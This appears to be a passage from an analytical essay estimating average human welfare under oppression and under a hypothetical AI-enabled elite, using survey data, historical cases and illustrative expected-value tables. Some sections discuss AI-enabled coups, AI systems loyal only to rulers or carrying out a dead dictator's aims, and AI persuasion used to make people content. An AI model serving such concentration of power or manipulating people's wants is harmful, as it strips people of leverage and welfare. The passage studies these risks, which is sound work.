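Frederick Douglass escaped from slavery in Maryland and published his *Narrative* in 1845. He writes that as a boy he often regretted his own existence, and he thinks he would have killed himself without the hope of becoming free. He also explains why enslaved people nearly always told strangers that they were content. A white rider once asked an enslaved man whether his master treated him well, and the man, who didn't recognise the rider, said no. The rider was his master, who sold him to a trader a few weeks later.

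Interviewers can affect testimony even long after slavery has ended. Between 1936 and 1938 the Federal Writers' Project, a US government programme, collected more than 2,300 accounts from people who had been enslaved. Some spoke kindly of their former owners. But most of the people interviewed had been children under slavery and were now old and often poor, and most of the interviewers were white Southerners. The historian Paul Escott found in *Slavery Remembered* (1979) that people were more willing to criticise their former owners to black interviewers than to white ones.

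Most surviving slave narratives describe the United States, where the enslaved population grew through births. Conditions on Caribbean sugar plantations were deadlier. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, nearly nine in ten people were enslaved by 1789, and deaths exceeded births by so much that planters depended on new captives from Africa. Saint-Domingue may be the best historical candidate for a whole society with negative average welfare, but its enslaved workers left almost no first-person accounts. About 1.8 million of the 12.5 million Africans forced onto ships across the Atlantic died before they landed, and we have almost no record of what they thought.

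Primo Levi, who survived Auschwitz, argued in *The Drowned and the Saved* (1986) that survivors aren't the true witnesses, because they were a small and untypical minority who had luck, a useful skill or some privilege. Most of the prisoners who suffered the worst died in the camps.

Former prisoners of the Gulag, the Soviet system of labour camps, disagreed about whether imprisonment had any value. Alexander Solzhenitsyn blessed his prison for what it had taught him, but imagined the dead replying that this was easy for a survivor to say. Varlam Shalamov, who spent many years in the Kolyma camps in the Soviet far east, thought the camps taught nobody anything good. Their disagreement makes little difference to the welfare of prisoners who starved in their first winter, but it could matter for others if moral growth is part of welfare, as some objective list theorists believe.

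These cases are better evidence about the worst lives than about averages, since even very cruel states have usually kept most people outside the camps. In the early 1950s the Gulag held about 2.5 million people, or around 1.4% of the Soviet population. If everyone else had a welfare of +3 a year, the average would fall to zero only if each prisoner's welfare were about −211. If each prisoner's welfare were −10, the state would have to imprison 23% of the population, and the enslaved share of Saint-Domingue's population was well above that.

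North Korea is the closest modern example of a closed dictatorship. A United Nations commission of inquiry concluded in 2014 that the state was committing crimes against humanity and estimated that it held 80,000 to 120,000 political prisoners. Much of what outsiders know comes from refugees, about 34,000 of whom have reached South Korea from a country of some 26 million. Most are women, and most come from provinces near the Chinese border, so they can tell us little about the families who do well in Pyongyang or people who never had a chance to leave. A few accounts have proved unreliable. Shin Dong-hyuk, the best-known camp survivor, admitted in 2015 that parts of his story were wrong.

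The rulers in all these cases needed people's labour, so they had some reason to keep workers alive and also a reason to drive them hard. An elite served by machines would have neither reason.

### What suicide rates can show

A low suicide rate might suggest that people under oppression still find life better than nothing, but it evidently doesn't mean that they are satisfied with their lives. Finland ranks first in happiness and Afghanistan last, yet the World Health Organization estimates that about 15 per 100,000 people in Finland died by suicide in 2019, compared with about 4 in Afghanistan. Afghan records are poor, and families have reasons to hide a suicide. Mary Daly and colleagues (2011) found that happier American states also tend to have higher suicide rates, and suggested that unhappy people may feel worse when those around them are doing well.

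Dasgupta's reasons why miserable people carry on living are especially strong under oppression. Islam forbids suicide, and many Afghans have children or parents who would go hungry without them. North Korean refugees say that the state treats suicide as treason and punishes the family. Captors may also prevent suicide. Slave ships carried nets to catch people who jumped overboard, and crews force-fed those who refused to eat. Levi thought suicide was rare in Auschwitz because prisoners were completely occupied with staying alive. Historians disagree about how rare it was in Nazi camps, where guards sometimes recorded murders as suicides.

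Suicidal thoughts are a more sensitive sign than deaths, but they are harder to interpret, because someone can think about suicide during a crisis and later be glad to be alive. *Overview and understanding of mental health and psychosocial support in Afghanistan* cites a study of 217 university students in the months after the takeover, in which 38.6% reported more thoughts of suicide. Most were women, and all were highly educated, so they had lost more than most Afghans.

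A sharp rise in suicides suggests that some people's lives have become much worse, but it is weak evidence about average welfare. Even at a rate of 100 per 100,000, which would be extremely high for a country, 99.9% of people don't kill themselves in a given year.

People may risk death to escape even if their welfare at home is above zero. Suppose we score dying as zero, and a woman who tries to escape has a 70% chance of reaching a country where her welfare would be 5 and a 30% chance of dying. If she cares only about her own welfare, she should go whenever her welfare at home would be below 0.7 × 5 = 3.5. Her escape shows that life abroad would be a lot better, but her life at home might have been good.

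The result is different if guards torture the people they catch. If that outcome scores −20 instead of 0, the expected value of the attempt is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 20 = −2.5. A woman who knows the odds and still goes must expect her life at home to score below −2.5, which would be evidence of negative welfare. However, nobody has trustworthy figures for the odds or for the −20, and many people escape partly to feed or free their families.

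### Contentment and lowered expectations

Most of the Afghans Gallup interviewed were not content. If an elite ruled for generations, people who had never known anything else might answer differently, and an assessor would have to decide whether to believe them.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster describes adaptive preference formation, in which a person stops wanting what she can't have, through a process she doesn't control or notice. The title refers to the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguishes adaptive preference formation from deliberate planning, as when someone thinks it over and teaches herself to value a quiet life. One sign of an adaptive preference is that it reverses when the option becomes available. If a woman says she has no interest in voting but changes her mind as soon as she is allowed to, the ban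 probably explains her earlier lack of interest.

The economist Amartya Sen cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, that asked widows and widowers about their health. Of the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows, although widows in that society were generally worse off. Sen concludes that very deprived people may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and stop complaining, so that measures based on their satisfaction understate their deprivation.

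Martha Nussbaum makes a similar case in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades. Jayamma earned less than the men and had no chance of promotion, but she seemed to accept this as the way things were. Nussbaum proposes judging lives by what people are actually able to do and be, using a list that includes health, bodily safety, friendship and control over one's surroundings.

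Others think this underestimates the women. Serene Khader argues in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that people who go along with oppressive arrangements often know they deserve better and are accepting the best deal available. Someone like Jayamma may have decided that complaining would only get her fired. If so, her silence would reflect her options and be very weak evidence of her expectations.

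A person living under severe oppression may report being content for at least three reasons. She may be afraid to complain, in which case her score doesn't reflect how she feels. She may have lowered her standard, so that she now rates a day 5 that she would once have rated 2, although it feels no better. Or she may really feel better, because she has found friends and interests within the limits set for her. A hedonist should count that last improvement in full, while Nussbaum would count the friendships but still say that she lacks something important.

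Psychologists have found that people adapt to some misfortunes much better than to others. In a 1978 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues, 29 people paralysed in accidents rated their present happiness at an average of 2.96 on a scale from 0 to 5, which was above the midpoint but below the comparison group's 3.82. Later research that followed people for years found less adaptation. Richard Lucas (2007) found lasting falls in life satisfaction after the onset of disability, and Andrew Clark and colleagues (2016) found little sign that people get used to poverty. If hunger, pain and fear are equally hard to get used to, a cruel elite couldn't count on its subjects becoming content, though subjects who were kept comfortable might become content quickly.

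To tell a lowered standard from a real improvement, researchers can check whether other signs of welfare rise along with the ladder score. If ratings go up while people sleep, eat and laugh no more than before, people have probably lowered their standard. Researchers can also ask people who have left to rate their old lives again, although a refugee who has since known freedom may judge the past more harshly than it felt at the time. People who have just lost their freedom may make the same comparison. An Afghan woman who was at university in 2020 has a clear idea of the life she could be living, so her ladder score in 2023 may be lower than her daughter's will be after an equally bad year.

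### How many people are below zero now

The philosopher William MacAskill tentatively suggests in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that about 10% of people alive have lives below neutral. That would be roughly 800 million people. He warns that life satisfaction surveys are better for comparing groups than for measuring anyone's absolute level of welfare.

Another calculation, based on 2020 ladder scores from 142 countries, puts 6.37% of people below the neutral point. It sets that point at 0.949, the geometric mean of 0.6 from Ghana and Kenya and 1.5 from Britain. The precision is misleading because the calculation spreads each country's answers along a smooth curve, while respondents choose whole numbers. With any neutral point between 0 and 1, the only people below it are those who answered 0.

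On the same curve, the share of humanity below zero depends heavily on the neutral point. Raising it from 0.949 to 1.44 puts 10% of people below zero. A neutral point of 2.59, almost exactly Dupret and Plant's weighted average, puts 20% below zero, and 5.22 puts half below.

Average welfare is less sensitive to the choice of neutral point, because the world's average ladder score in this calculation is 5.14, well above all but the two highest neutral points. Afghanistan's average fell by almost 2.7 points between the 2013 and 2026 editions of the *World Happiness Report*. A fall of that size everywhere would lower the world average to about 2.4, which is below four of the eight neutral points.

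## How an elite with AI might treat everyone else

How far people's life ratings fell under an AI-enabled elite would depend largely on what the elite wanted from them. The elite might keep people comfortable, ignore them, repress them by force, or hurt them on purpose. Each has some precedent, although past rulers always needed somebody's work or obedience.

| Outcome | What the rulers want | Nearest precedent | Effect on most people's welfare |
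|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable dependence | Nothing, or for people to do well | Citizens of the Gulf oil states | Probably positive |
| Neglect | Nothing, or the land people live on | The Highland Clearances | Low, and negative for people who go hungry |
| Repression | Safety from revolt | North Korea | Mildly positive to clearly negative |
| Deliberate cruelty | Suffering itself | Torture of supposed enemies | Far below zero for the victims |

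One elite could do all four at once, for example by keeping most citizens comfortable while torturing a minority.

### How people lose their leverage

Governments have had practical reasons to keep people healthy and educated, besides any moral ones. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states have served human interests largely because they couldn't run without human participation. Workers can strike, taxpayers can demand a say in how the government spends their money, and soldiers can refuse to fire. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, the commandos they expected to storm the Russian parliament refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that leaders could have an AI workforce loyal only to them.

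The computer scientist David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in 2025 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because countries with educated, free citizens had better armies and richer economies.

Being needed protects people only if they can refuse to work and are hard to replace. The planters of Saint-Domingue needed enslaved workers and still worked them to death, because they could buy more. AI would remove the protection that comes from being needed, but also the main reason for forced labour.

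In a simple model of this change, a ruler spends *G* of total output *Y* on everyone else and keeps the rest. Let *A* be how much he cares about all other people combined, compared with himself, and let β be the percentage by which output rises when *G* rises by 1%.

1. Output depends on what he spends on people, so *Y* = *kG*^β, where *k* is a constant.
2. He chooses *G* to make ln(*Y* − *G*) + *A* × ln(*G*) as large as possible.
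3. At the best choice, spending slightly more gains him nothing, which gives β*Y* − *G* + *A*(*Y* − *G*) = 0.
4. Therefore *G* ÷ *Y* = (*A* + β) ÷ (1 + *A*).

If β is 0.55, close to the share of income that now goes to workers, even a completely selfish ruler spends 55% of output on other people. (On a sugar plantation, some of that spending went on overseers.) If machines do all the work, β is zero, so a selfish ruler spends nothing on other people and one with an *A* of 0.01 spends about 1% of output.

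A ruler whose *A* is zero has no reason to help people or hurt them, so from their loss of leverage alone we should expect indifference. Cruelty would require another motive, such as hatred, fear of revolt, or a wish to use the land people live on.

Oil states are a partial test, because their governments can fund themselves with oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens' work. Saudi Arabia's rulers share enough of the money that people there rate their lives about as highly as Americans do. Oil made Equatorial Guinea one of the richest countries in Africa per person, but most people remained poor under a president who has held power since 1979. So rulers who don't depend on taxes can be generous or neglectful. Both governments still rely on human soldiers and officials, though, so neither case shows how a ruler who didn't need people would behave.

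### How cheap generosity could become

80,000 Hours suggests that AI could create so much wealth that most people would live better than today's very richest, if those in power allowed it. The rulers might not have to be very generous. World output is now around $110 trillion a year. If AI made it a hundred times larger, the low end of what Duvenaud imagines, the ruler with an *A* of 0.01 would give away about $109 trillion a year, or $13,600 for each of eight billion people.

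Even a much stingier elite might keep people out of extreme poverty. Rich governments gave about 0.33% of national income in foreign aid in 2024. The same share of the larger economy would come to about $4,500 a year per person, or $12 a day, whereas more than 800 million people now live on less than $3 a day.

However, this assumes that the elite would divide the money equally, which donors don't do now. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that rich countries are fairly content to let people in poor countries starve, although preventing it would cost them very little. She considers mass starvation a serious possibility if AI takes people's livelihoods and a few companies or countries hold all the power.

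In a milder future that Hadshar describes, elections continue, but AI systems run by big technology companies help choose the candidates. Nobody has a job, and the candidate who offers the best handouts wins. People accept this because they are getting richer, while a few oligarchs decide everything important. Most people would have lost their power but would be materially better off than now.

Losing work might make people miserable, since unemployed people rate their lives much lower than people with jobs. But some of this gap seems to come from failing to do what others expect of them. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became markedly more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, though their days hardly changed. If nobody worked, being out of work might carry little shame. But people living on an elite's handouts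 would lack the savings and pensions that retired people feel they have earned.

Duvenaud thinks dependence could also damage people's relationships. At present, one person can usually get richer without making a neighbour poorer. If everyone lives on a fixed pool of handouts, any extra money for one group comes from the others, so each group has a reason to argue that the others' way of life deserves less. A musician might resent a neighbour's large family, and each would have reason to want the other kept quiet. The rulers could avoid this by making the payments equal and unconditional, or by enlarging the pool as the economy grew.

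### Neglect and early death

If the elite relied on its own machines and left everyone else alone, other people could in principle carry on much as before. Farmers could still grow food and sell it to teachers. They would be poor compared with the elite, but not necessarily poorer than they are today. *Gradual Disempowerment* similarly distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people fall behind while becoming better off, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet their basic needs.

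Neglect becomes deadly when people lose access to what they live on. Between about 1750 and 1860, landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted tens of thousands of tenants, often to make room for sheep, which were more profitable. Most landlords probably didn't wish their tenants harm. Many of those evicted went to the coast, the cities or Canada, but people evicted by an elite that controlled the whole world might have nowhere to go.

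Starvation is terrible, but milder suffering can add up to more if it lasts much longer. Suppose eight billion people lose their food supply and die after six months at a welfare of −10 a year. Their suffering adds up to −40 billion. If the elite instead kept eight billion people alive at −1 a year for a century, the total would be −800 billion, twenty times as much. Most of those who starved would also have had good lives until then, so their average lifetime welfare could still be positive. This doesn't make mass starvation the lesser wrong, since it would also deprive the victims of the good years they might have had.

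Long-term neglect would lower average welfare for longer, because people might survive on bad land, with little medicine and no legal protection, and have children in the same conditions. The poorest countries give some idea of how they would fare. Sierra Leone's average ladder score of 3.25 is above six of the eight neutral points in the surveys, so subsistence without war or persecution may well be better than neutral. An indifferent elite could therefore make people much poorer, or kill most of them, without producing a large population whose whole lives were bad.

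### When land and energy run short

The argument that generosity would be cheap depends on the economy growing faster than the price of what people need. Duvenaud expects a long period in which people enjoy something like luxury apartments while the machine economy keeps doubling, until land or energy becomes scarce again and people have to compete with machines for it. In his example, a small group of people use an acre of land and its sunlight, and the government comes to see this as indecent because the same resources could support millions of digital minds.

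The limit might not be far away. People now use about 20 terawatts of energy, while the Earth's surface absorbs about 80,000 terawatts of sunlight. Energy use would reach that level after twelve doublings, which would take twelve years at one doubling a year, or roughly four centuries at 2% growth a year. Energy from space or nuclear fusion could postpone the shortage, although waste heat would then become a problem on Earth.

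If people receive 1% of all income and nearly all spending goes to land and energy, they can buy only about 1% of the land and energy. Farming takes up about 45% of the world's habitable land today, so eight billion people couldn't feed themselves from 1% of the land by present methods. Factories might make food with much less land, but people would still depend on that technology and on whoever ran it.

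Duvenaud admits that this is one of the fuzzier parts of his case, and that humans might keep a small income from the machine economy indefinitely. An elite with no rivals could also decide to stop growing, or to leave people a continent. Competing rulers would find this harder, because a ruler who set land aside for people would fall behind rivals who used theirs to get ahead. Scarcity therefore threatens people more under competing elites than under a single secure one.

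### Reasons to repress and reasons to stop

Autocrats repress people partly because they fear losing power. 80,000 Hours notes that if nobody could remove autocrats, they would no longer have a rational motive to censor speech or torture dissidents, though they might still do so out of spite or fanaticism.

Before the elite was secure, the motive for repression could be stronger than it is today. Duvenaud expects that once 30% or 40% of people have nothing to do all day, states won't be able to tolerate the protests they tolerate now. Governments would also no longer need to let people move around freely to get to work. However, in a 2026 opinion piece, *Will AI increase or ease inequality?*, Rafizadeh argues that millions of people who have lost their livelihoods have power through their numbers, and that leaders who want stability would have a strong reason to share the wealth. This is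 plausible while unrest can still bring down a government, but rulers could ignore unrest once machines do the policing.

How secure would they have to feel? Repression pays for a selfish ruler if

(reduction in the chance of losing power) × (what he would lose) > (cost of repression).

AI could make all three quantities extreme. If the elite's economy produces $11,000 trillion a year, reducing the yearly risk of overthrow by one in a million is worth $11 billion a year. Even rulers who were almost perfectly safe might therefore pay for a lot of surveillance, especially since AI would make it cheap. The 80,000 Hours argument works only if the risk is too low to justify even cheap surveillance, or if the rulers don't reason this way.

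But surveillance reduces people's welfare much less than terror does. In *Spin Dictators* (2022), Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman describe how many autocrats have moved from mass violence to controlling the news and pretending to be democrats. An elite that could detect a conspiracy as soon as it began would have little need to frighten everyone else with public executions, and most people living under total surveillance might never meet a policeman.

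Dictators have also had more to fear from their colleagues than from the public. Milan Svolik found that of 303 dictators who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008, 205 fell to coups and only 32 to popular uprisings. If AI systems replaced generals and ministers, there would be fewer people to purge. Stalin's purges of officials spread to hundreds of thousands of ordinary people, partly because his police relied on forced confessions and denunciations. Better surveillance would make those methods unnecessary.

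In *How to stop the AI apocalypse*, another 2026 opinion piece, Basu thinks the realistic danger is that a few very wealthy people will use AI to impose "the North Korean model gone global". Parts of that model would suit an AI-enabled elite, such as its control of information and closed borders. But the North Korean state depends on its people's labour and spends perhaps a quarter of national income on its armed forces while many of its people are malnourished. An elite with machine workers and no foreign enemies could control people in the same way without leaving them hungry.

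### Who ends up in charge

The rulers considered so far have been selfish and sometimes afraid, but some might be kind. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that someone might take power reluctantly, to stop others from building unsafe AI, and then try to improve the world. Lee Kuan Yew restricted the opposition in Singapore for decades while living standards rose enormously. But he needed skilled workers and foreign investors, so his record is weak evidence of how he would have treated people he didn't need.

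One common reply is that power corrupts. A ruler who means well at first will sometimes find other people's interests inconvenient, and if his power is secure, he can ignore them without consequence. Another is that coups attract people of bad character, though an elite could also come to power without a coup. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) attributes most of the risk to routes that involve a head of government, such as a democratic leader joining forces with an AI company or an autocracy overtaking the democracies. Elected leaders have at least had to persuade voters, while autocrats have usually had to defeat rivals ruthlessly.

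The number of rulers matters too, because the kindest and cruellest members of a group could affect everyone else's welfare more than the typical member does. If a thousand people each controlled a thousandth of that $11,000 trillion, one generous member could give everyone on Earth $1,375 a year, just under $4 a day. A sadist with the same resources could torture millions, unless the others stopped it. The average character of the elite might therefore matter less than whether its members could veto one another's treatment of people.

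### Cruelty for its own sake

Rulers who are afraid cause suffering as a means to an end, so they have a reason to stop when they feel safe. Sadists enjoy others' suffering, and fanatics may believe that their enemies deserve it, so neither has that reason to stop. Researchers who study ideological fanaticism define it by complete certainty, a division of the world into good and evil people, and a willingness to use any amount of violence. They argue that as technology gets better at preventing famine and disease, a larger share of the remaining harm will be intentional.

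The researchers' main historical evidence is a list of 116 episodes since 1800 in which mass violence killed more than 100,000 people. The ten worst account for 68% of the 266 million deaths, and the researchers judge fanaticism to be among the most important causes of eight of them. The exceptions are King Leopold's rule in the Congo, driven mainly by greed, and the First World War.

Critics object that the list gives too much weight to belief and too little to unequal power. The Mongols and the European colonial powers killed enormous numbers of people largely because their victims couldn't stop them, and because the list starts in 1800, it omits most of the Atlantic slave trade. The researchers answer that a conqueror who only wants land or tribute has no reason to make people suffer indefinitely, and that the United States dominated the world after 1990 without comparable atrocities.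 The critics reply that the values of whoever holds power can change, so people are safe only if they can fight back.

The classification of ideologies as fanatical may also be circular. In 1965 and 1966 the Indonesian army and its allies killed at least 500,000 supposed communists, with American encouragement. When a critic cited this as a crime that liberal democracies had supported, one of the researchers attributed it to fanatical anti-communism. That may be right, but if an ideology counts as fanatical because it leads to mass killing, the claim that fanatics do most of the killing follows largely from the definition.

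The list has a more basic limitation for estimating welfare, which is that it counts deaths. Most of these killers wanted their victims gone, and an elite that killed its enemies would, like the neglectful one, leave few people alive to suffer for long. The worry about negative average welfare requires rulers who want to keep people alive in pain. Interrogators in Stalin's prisons and at the Khmer Rouge's Tuol Sleng often tortured people beyond any practical purpose, but they mostly wanted confessions, and their prisoners usually died soon afterwards.

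The researchers also surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries about lasting punishment, and analysed the 1,084 who met their criteria for inclusion. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% consistently endorsed creating a hell in which some people would suffer extreme pain forever, as did 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. People who scored higher for sadism or fanaticism were somewhat more likely to agree (correlations of 0.25 to 0.37). I would not read these percentages as the shares who would build such a place if they could, because the questions were abstract, the samples came from online panels, and many people gave contradictory answers.

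When asked what share of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, more than half of respondents said at least 1%, and a quarter said at least 7%. By the same calculation as for the Gulag, with everyone else at +3 a year, punishing 1% of people would bring the average to zero only if each victim's welfare were −297. If 7% were punished, each victim's welfare would have to be about −40. An elite that tortured 1% of humanity, or eighty million people, would be among the worst in history, but average welfare could still be positive unless the torture was far worse than survey scales can record.

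The share of people punished might not stay at 1%. During the French Terror and China's Cultural Revolution, people proved their loyalty by demanding harsher measures against a growing list of enemies. An elite of fanatics could keep finding new people to punish if nobody outside the movement could stop it. The researchers' most extreme case is a ruler who decides to build the hell described in scripture, though mainstream Christian and Muslim theology reserves that judgement for God.

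### Why an elite's rule might not end

Some of the worst tyrannies of the last century ended or eased when the ruler died or another country invaded. Within weeks of Stalin's death in 1953, his successors announced an amnesty that freed about 1.2 million prisoners. Vietnam's invasion drove the Khmer Rouge from power in 1979, after they had killed about a quarter of Cambodians in less than four years.

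An AI-enabled elite could close off both of these exits. 80,000 Hours notes that AI systems could go on pursuing a dictator's aims after his death, and that a single world government would have no foreign enemies. Strikes and uprisings would fail because the economy and the army wouldn't need the people taking part. Medicine that greatly extended life might also keep the original rulers in power.

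Lock-in prolongs kind rule as well as cruel rule. Suppose that each new ruler has a 30% chance of being cruel, regardless of the last one, and rules for twenty years. A run of cruel rulers then lasts 20 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 29 years on average, and over a long history about 30% of years are bad. If the first ruler's aims are locked in instead, there is a 30% chance that every year is bad and a 70% chance that none is. The expected share of bad years is still 30%, but if the locked-in aims are cruel, people have no prospect of relief.

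In practice, replacing rulers probably does better than this, because people can learn from a bad ruler and try to prevent another. Locked-in rulers might also preserve their mistakes, just as a well-meaning Roman emperor with such power could have made slavery permanent.

Whether people can leave matters just as much for their welfare. Around three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and rulers who are losing people that quickly have a reason to treat them better. Under a world government, people would have nowhere to go. Death also limits suffering, but captors have sometimes prevented it, as slave-ship crews did by force-feeding captives. With constant surveillance and advanced medicine, an elite could keep people alive for a very long time in conditions that would otherwise kill them. Indifferent rulers would have no reason to do this,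 so it would mostly make outcomes under cruel rulers worse.

### A population kept content

Rulers who wanted a quiet population might find it cheaper to make people content than to watch or punish them. *Gradual Disempowerment* mentions drugs and virtual worlds as possible means. AI systems could also persuade people to want less. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money, though changing what someone wants from life is surely harder.

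These methods affect welfare differently, depending on the theory:

| Method | Hedonism | Life satisfaction | Desire theories | Objective lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drug that keeps people happy | High | High, if they also judge their lives to be good | Low, if they still want other things | Low, apart from the pleasure |
| A convincing virtual world | High | High | Low, if they want real friends and achievements | Low, unless they share it with real people |
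| Persuading people to want only what they have | Higher only if they feel better | High | High, unless only informed desires count | About the same as before |

Nozick, who described the utility monster, also used an imaginary "experience machine" to argue against hedonism. Most people say they wouldn't plug into a machine that gave them any experiences they wanted, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels. But they may refuse partly because they prefer the life they already have. When Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine, 46% said they would stay. The figure rose to 87% if their real life was in a maximum-security prison.

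That last result is relevant here because people under an elite might be choosing between a pleasant illusion and a bleak reality that the elite had created. Entering the machine could be their best option, even on theories that value knowledge and achievement. It would still be a much worse life than the rulers could have allowed them.

A low score on an objective list needn't be negative, as with the comfortable woman who has no power. Most theories therefore rank this outcome above neglect or repression, and a hedonist might even prefer it to the present world.

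A ruler could use the same technology to make people suffer. People adapt to some misfortunes, and exhaustion or shock can dull pain, but a ruler with direct control over people's moods could block this relief. He could also withdraw the drug or switch off the virtual world at any time, and people who had depended on either all their lives might have no other way to live.

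## Calculating the expected value from several possible futures

Nobody knows whether an AI-enabled elite would keep people comfortable, neglect them, repress them or torture them. An assessor can still give each outcome a probability and an average welfare, and calculate the expected average. The numbers below are invented for illustration and are conditional on an elite ruling. Each welfare figure is a yearly average for people who live their whole lives under the elite, in ladder points above or below a neutral point of 1.26.

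| Outcome | Probability | Average welfare | Probability × welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable dependence | 45% | +3 | +1.35 |
| Neglect | 35% | +0.5 | +0.175 |
| Repression | 17% | −1.5 | −0.255 |
| Deliberate cruelty | 3% | −8 | −0.24 |
| Expected average | | | +1.03 |

The expected average is slightly positive, although there is a one-in-five chance of a world where the average life is bad.

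Two of the welfare figures have some basis in survey data. A welfare of +3 corresponds to a ladder score of 4.26, close to the 4.4 predicted for a country of average prosperity where hardly anyone is satisfied with their freedom. A welfare of +0.5 corresponds to 1.76, between Afghanistan's score and Sierra Leone's. The other two figures are lower than any survey could record, since someone at the bottom of the ladder has a welfare of −1.26. Using them means assuming that the scale continues downwards in equal steps.

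Some of these figures may be too low. If comfortable dependence were as good as life in Saudi Arabia is now, its value would be about +5.6 and the expected average would be about +2.2. If repression consisted mostly of surveillance, its value might be +1 instead of −1.5, and that change alone would raise the original expected average to about +1.5.

### What would make the result negative

Raising the neutral point from 1.26 to 2.82, the simple average of the eight survey estimates, lowers every welfare figure by 1.56. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the expected average falls by the same amount, from +1.03 to −0.53. The elite's behavior and the answers people would give to a survey stay the same.

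The result is zero when the neutral point is 1.26 + 1.03, or 2.29. Three of the eight survey estimates are lower and five are higher. An assessor who thinks 1.26 and 2.82 equally likely could average the two results and get +0.25, but reporting both is more informative. With the Saudi figure for comfortable dependence, the expected average stays positive even at a neutral point of 2.82, so the choice between these two neutral points doesn't always determine whether the result is positive or negative.

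The probabilities would have to change a lot to make the expected average negative. Moving one percentage point from comfortable dependence to repression lowers it by 0.045, so moving about 23 points would bring it to zero, with comfortable dependence then at 22% and repression at 40%.

For cruelty, suppose the other three outcomes keep their original proportions. Together they contribute 1.27 with a combined probability of 0.97, so their average is about 1.31. If *q* is the probability of cruelty, the expected average is zero when

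1.31 × (1 − *q*) − 8*q* = 0, so *q* = 1.31 ÷ 9.31, or about 14%.

If the probability stays at 3%, cruelty has to be much worse than −8. Its welfare *x* must satisfy

1.27 + 0.03*x* = 0, so *x* is about −42.

People can argue about the 14% using what they know of rulers and how they gain power. It is harder to judge whether −42 is realistic, because that depends on how bad the worst suffering can be.

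### When the outcomes have different populations

The calculation so far leaves out how many people live in each outcome. Suppose that half of humanity dies under neglect, and that cruel rulers force people to have children until there are 80 billion people to torment.

| Outcome | Probability | People (billions) | Total welfare (billions) | Probability × total (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable dependence | 45% | 8 | +24 | +10.8 |
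| Neglect | 35% | 4 | +2 | +0.7 |
| Repression | 17% | 8 | −12 | −2.04 |
| Deliberate cruelty | 3% | 80 | −640 | −19.2 |
| Expected total | | | | −9.74 |

The expected total welfare is −9.74 billion, but the expected average welfare is +1.03. Dividing the expected total by the expected population of 8.76 billion gives a third figure, about −1.11.

The +1.03 is the figure to use for how good the average life would be under an elite when the kind of elite is unknown. It weights each future by its probability, regardless of how many people live in it. The −9.74 billion is the figure for someone who holds the total view and wants to know whether elite rule would add more good lives than bad ones. The −1.11 is the expected welfare of a life picked at random from all four futures, with each life weighted by the probability of its future.

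Population size matters here mainly in the future where the rulers are cruel. If those rulers had only eight billion subjects, the expected total would be +7.54 billion. The total would become negative if they had more than about 39 billion subjects.

### An observer who could be anyone

The economist John Harsanyi gave a reason to care about average welfare. In work that began with *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953), he proposed judging a society as if you had an equal chance of being anyone in it. In a world of ten people, you would have a one-in-ten chance of living each life, so your expected welfare would be the average.

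Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) add in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that the observer must imagine having each person's tastes and other traits as well as their circumstances. An observer who imagines being a contented subject of the elite must therefore evaluate that life as the subject would. Anyone who distrusts contentment under oppression as a sign of welfare will distrust the observer's evaluation for the same reason.

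When we don't know which future will happen, the observer faces two lotteries, one for the future and one for the person. If the observer draws the future first, the chance of ending up in the cruel world is 3% and the expected welfare is +1.03. If the observer instead draws from all the possible lives, weighted by probability, the chance of ending up in the cruel world rises to about 27% because so many people live there, and the expected welfare falls to −1.11.

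The observer might also never exist. If there are 80 billion possible people and non-existence scores zero, the observer's expected welfare is −9.74 ÷ 80, or about −0.12. With a fixed pool of possible people, this method always ranks futures by their total. But it requires comparing a life with non-existence, which some philosophers think makes no sense. So Harsanyi's idea supports the average only if the observer is certain to exist and draws the future first. Harsanyi himself favoured the average, and Tarsney and Thomas list him among its few defenders.

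Harsanyi's observer maximises expected utility, which needn't be the same as expected welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give the example of a choice between giving two people five units of welfare each and giving one person ten and the other none. If utility rises in proportion to welfare, the observer is a utilitarian and is indifferent between the two. If each extra unit of welfare adds less utility than the one before, the observer prefers the equal split, to avoid the risk of getting nothing, and so gives priority to people who are worse off.

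Utilitarians therefore need the further assumption that a gamble's value for a person is its expected welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report Broome's view that this is implausible at first sight, since it implies that an even chance of doubling your welfare or losing all of it is just as good as keeping what you have. In the worked example, a cautious observer who counted each point below zero more than about 3.1 times as heavily as a point above it would get a negative result. This calculation treats everyone in an outcome as having the average welfare. A proper one would use each person's welfare, and some lives would be bad even under comfortable dependence.

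### Where the probabilities could come from

Figures like 45% or 3% can't come from history, because no past ruler could do without other people's work. They have to come from the judgement of experts, forecasters or the assessor. For example, in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts on related risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each of the first two rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and could revise their own.

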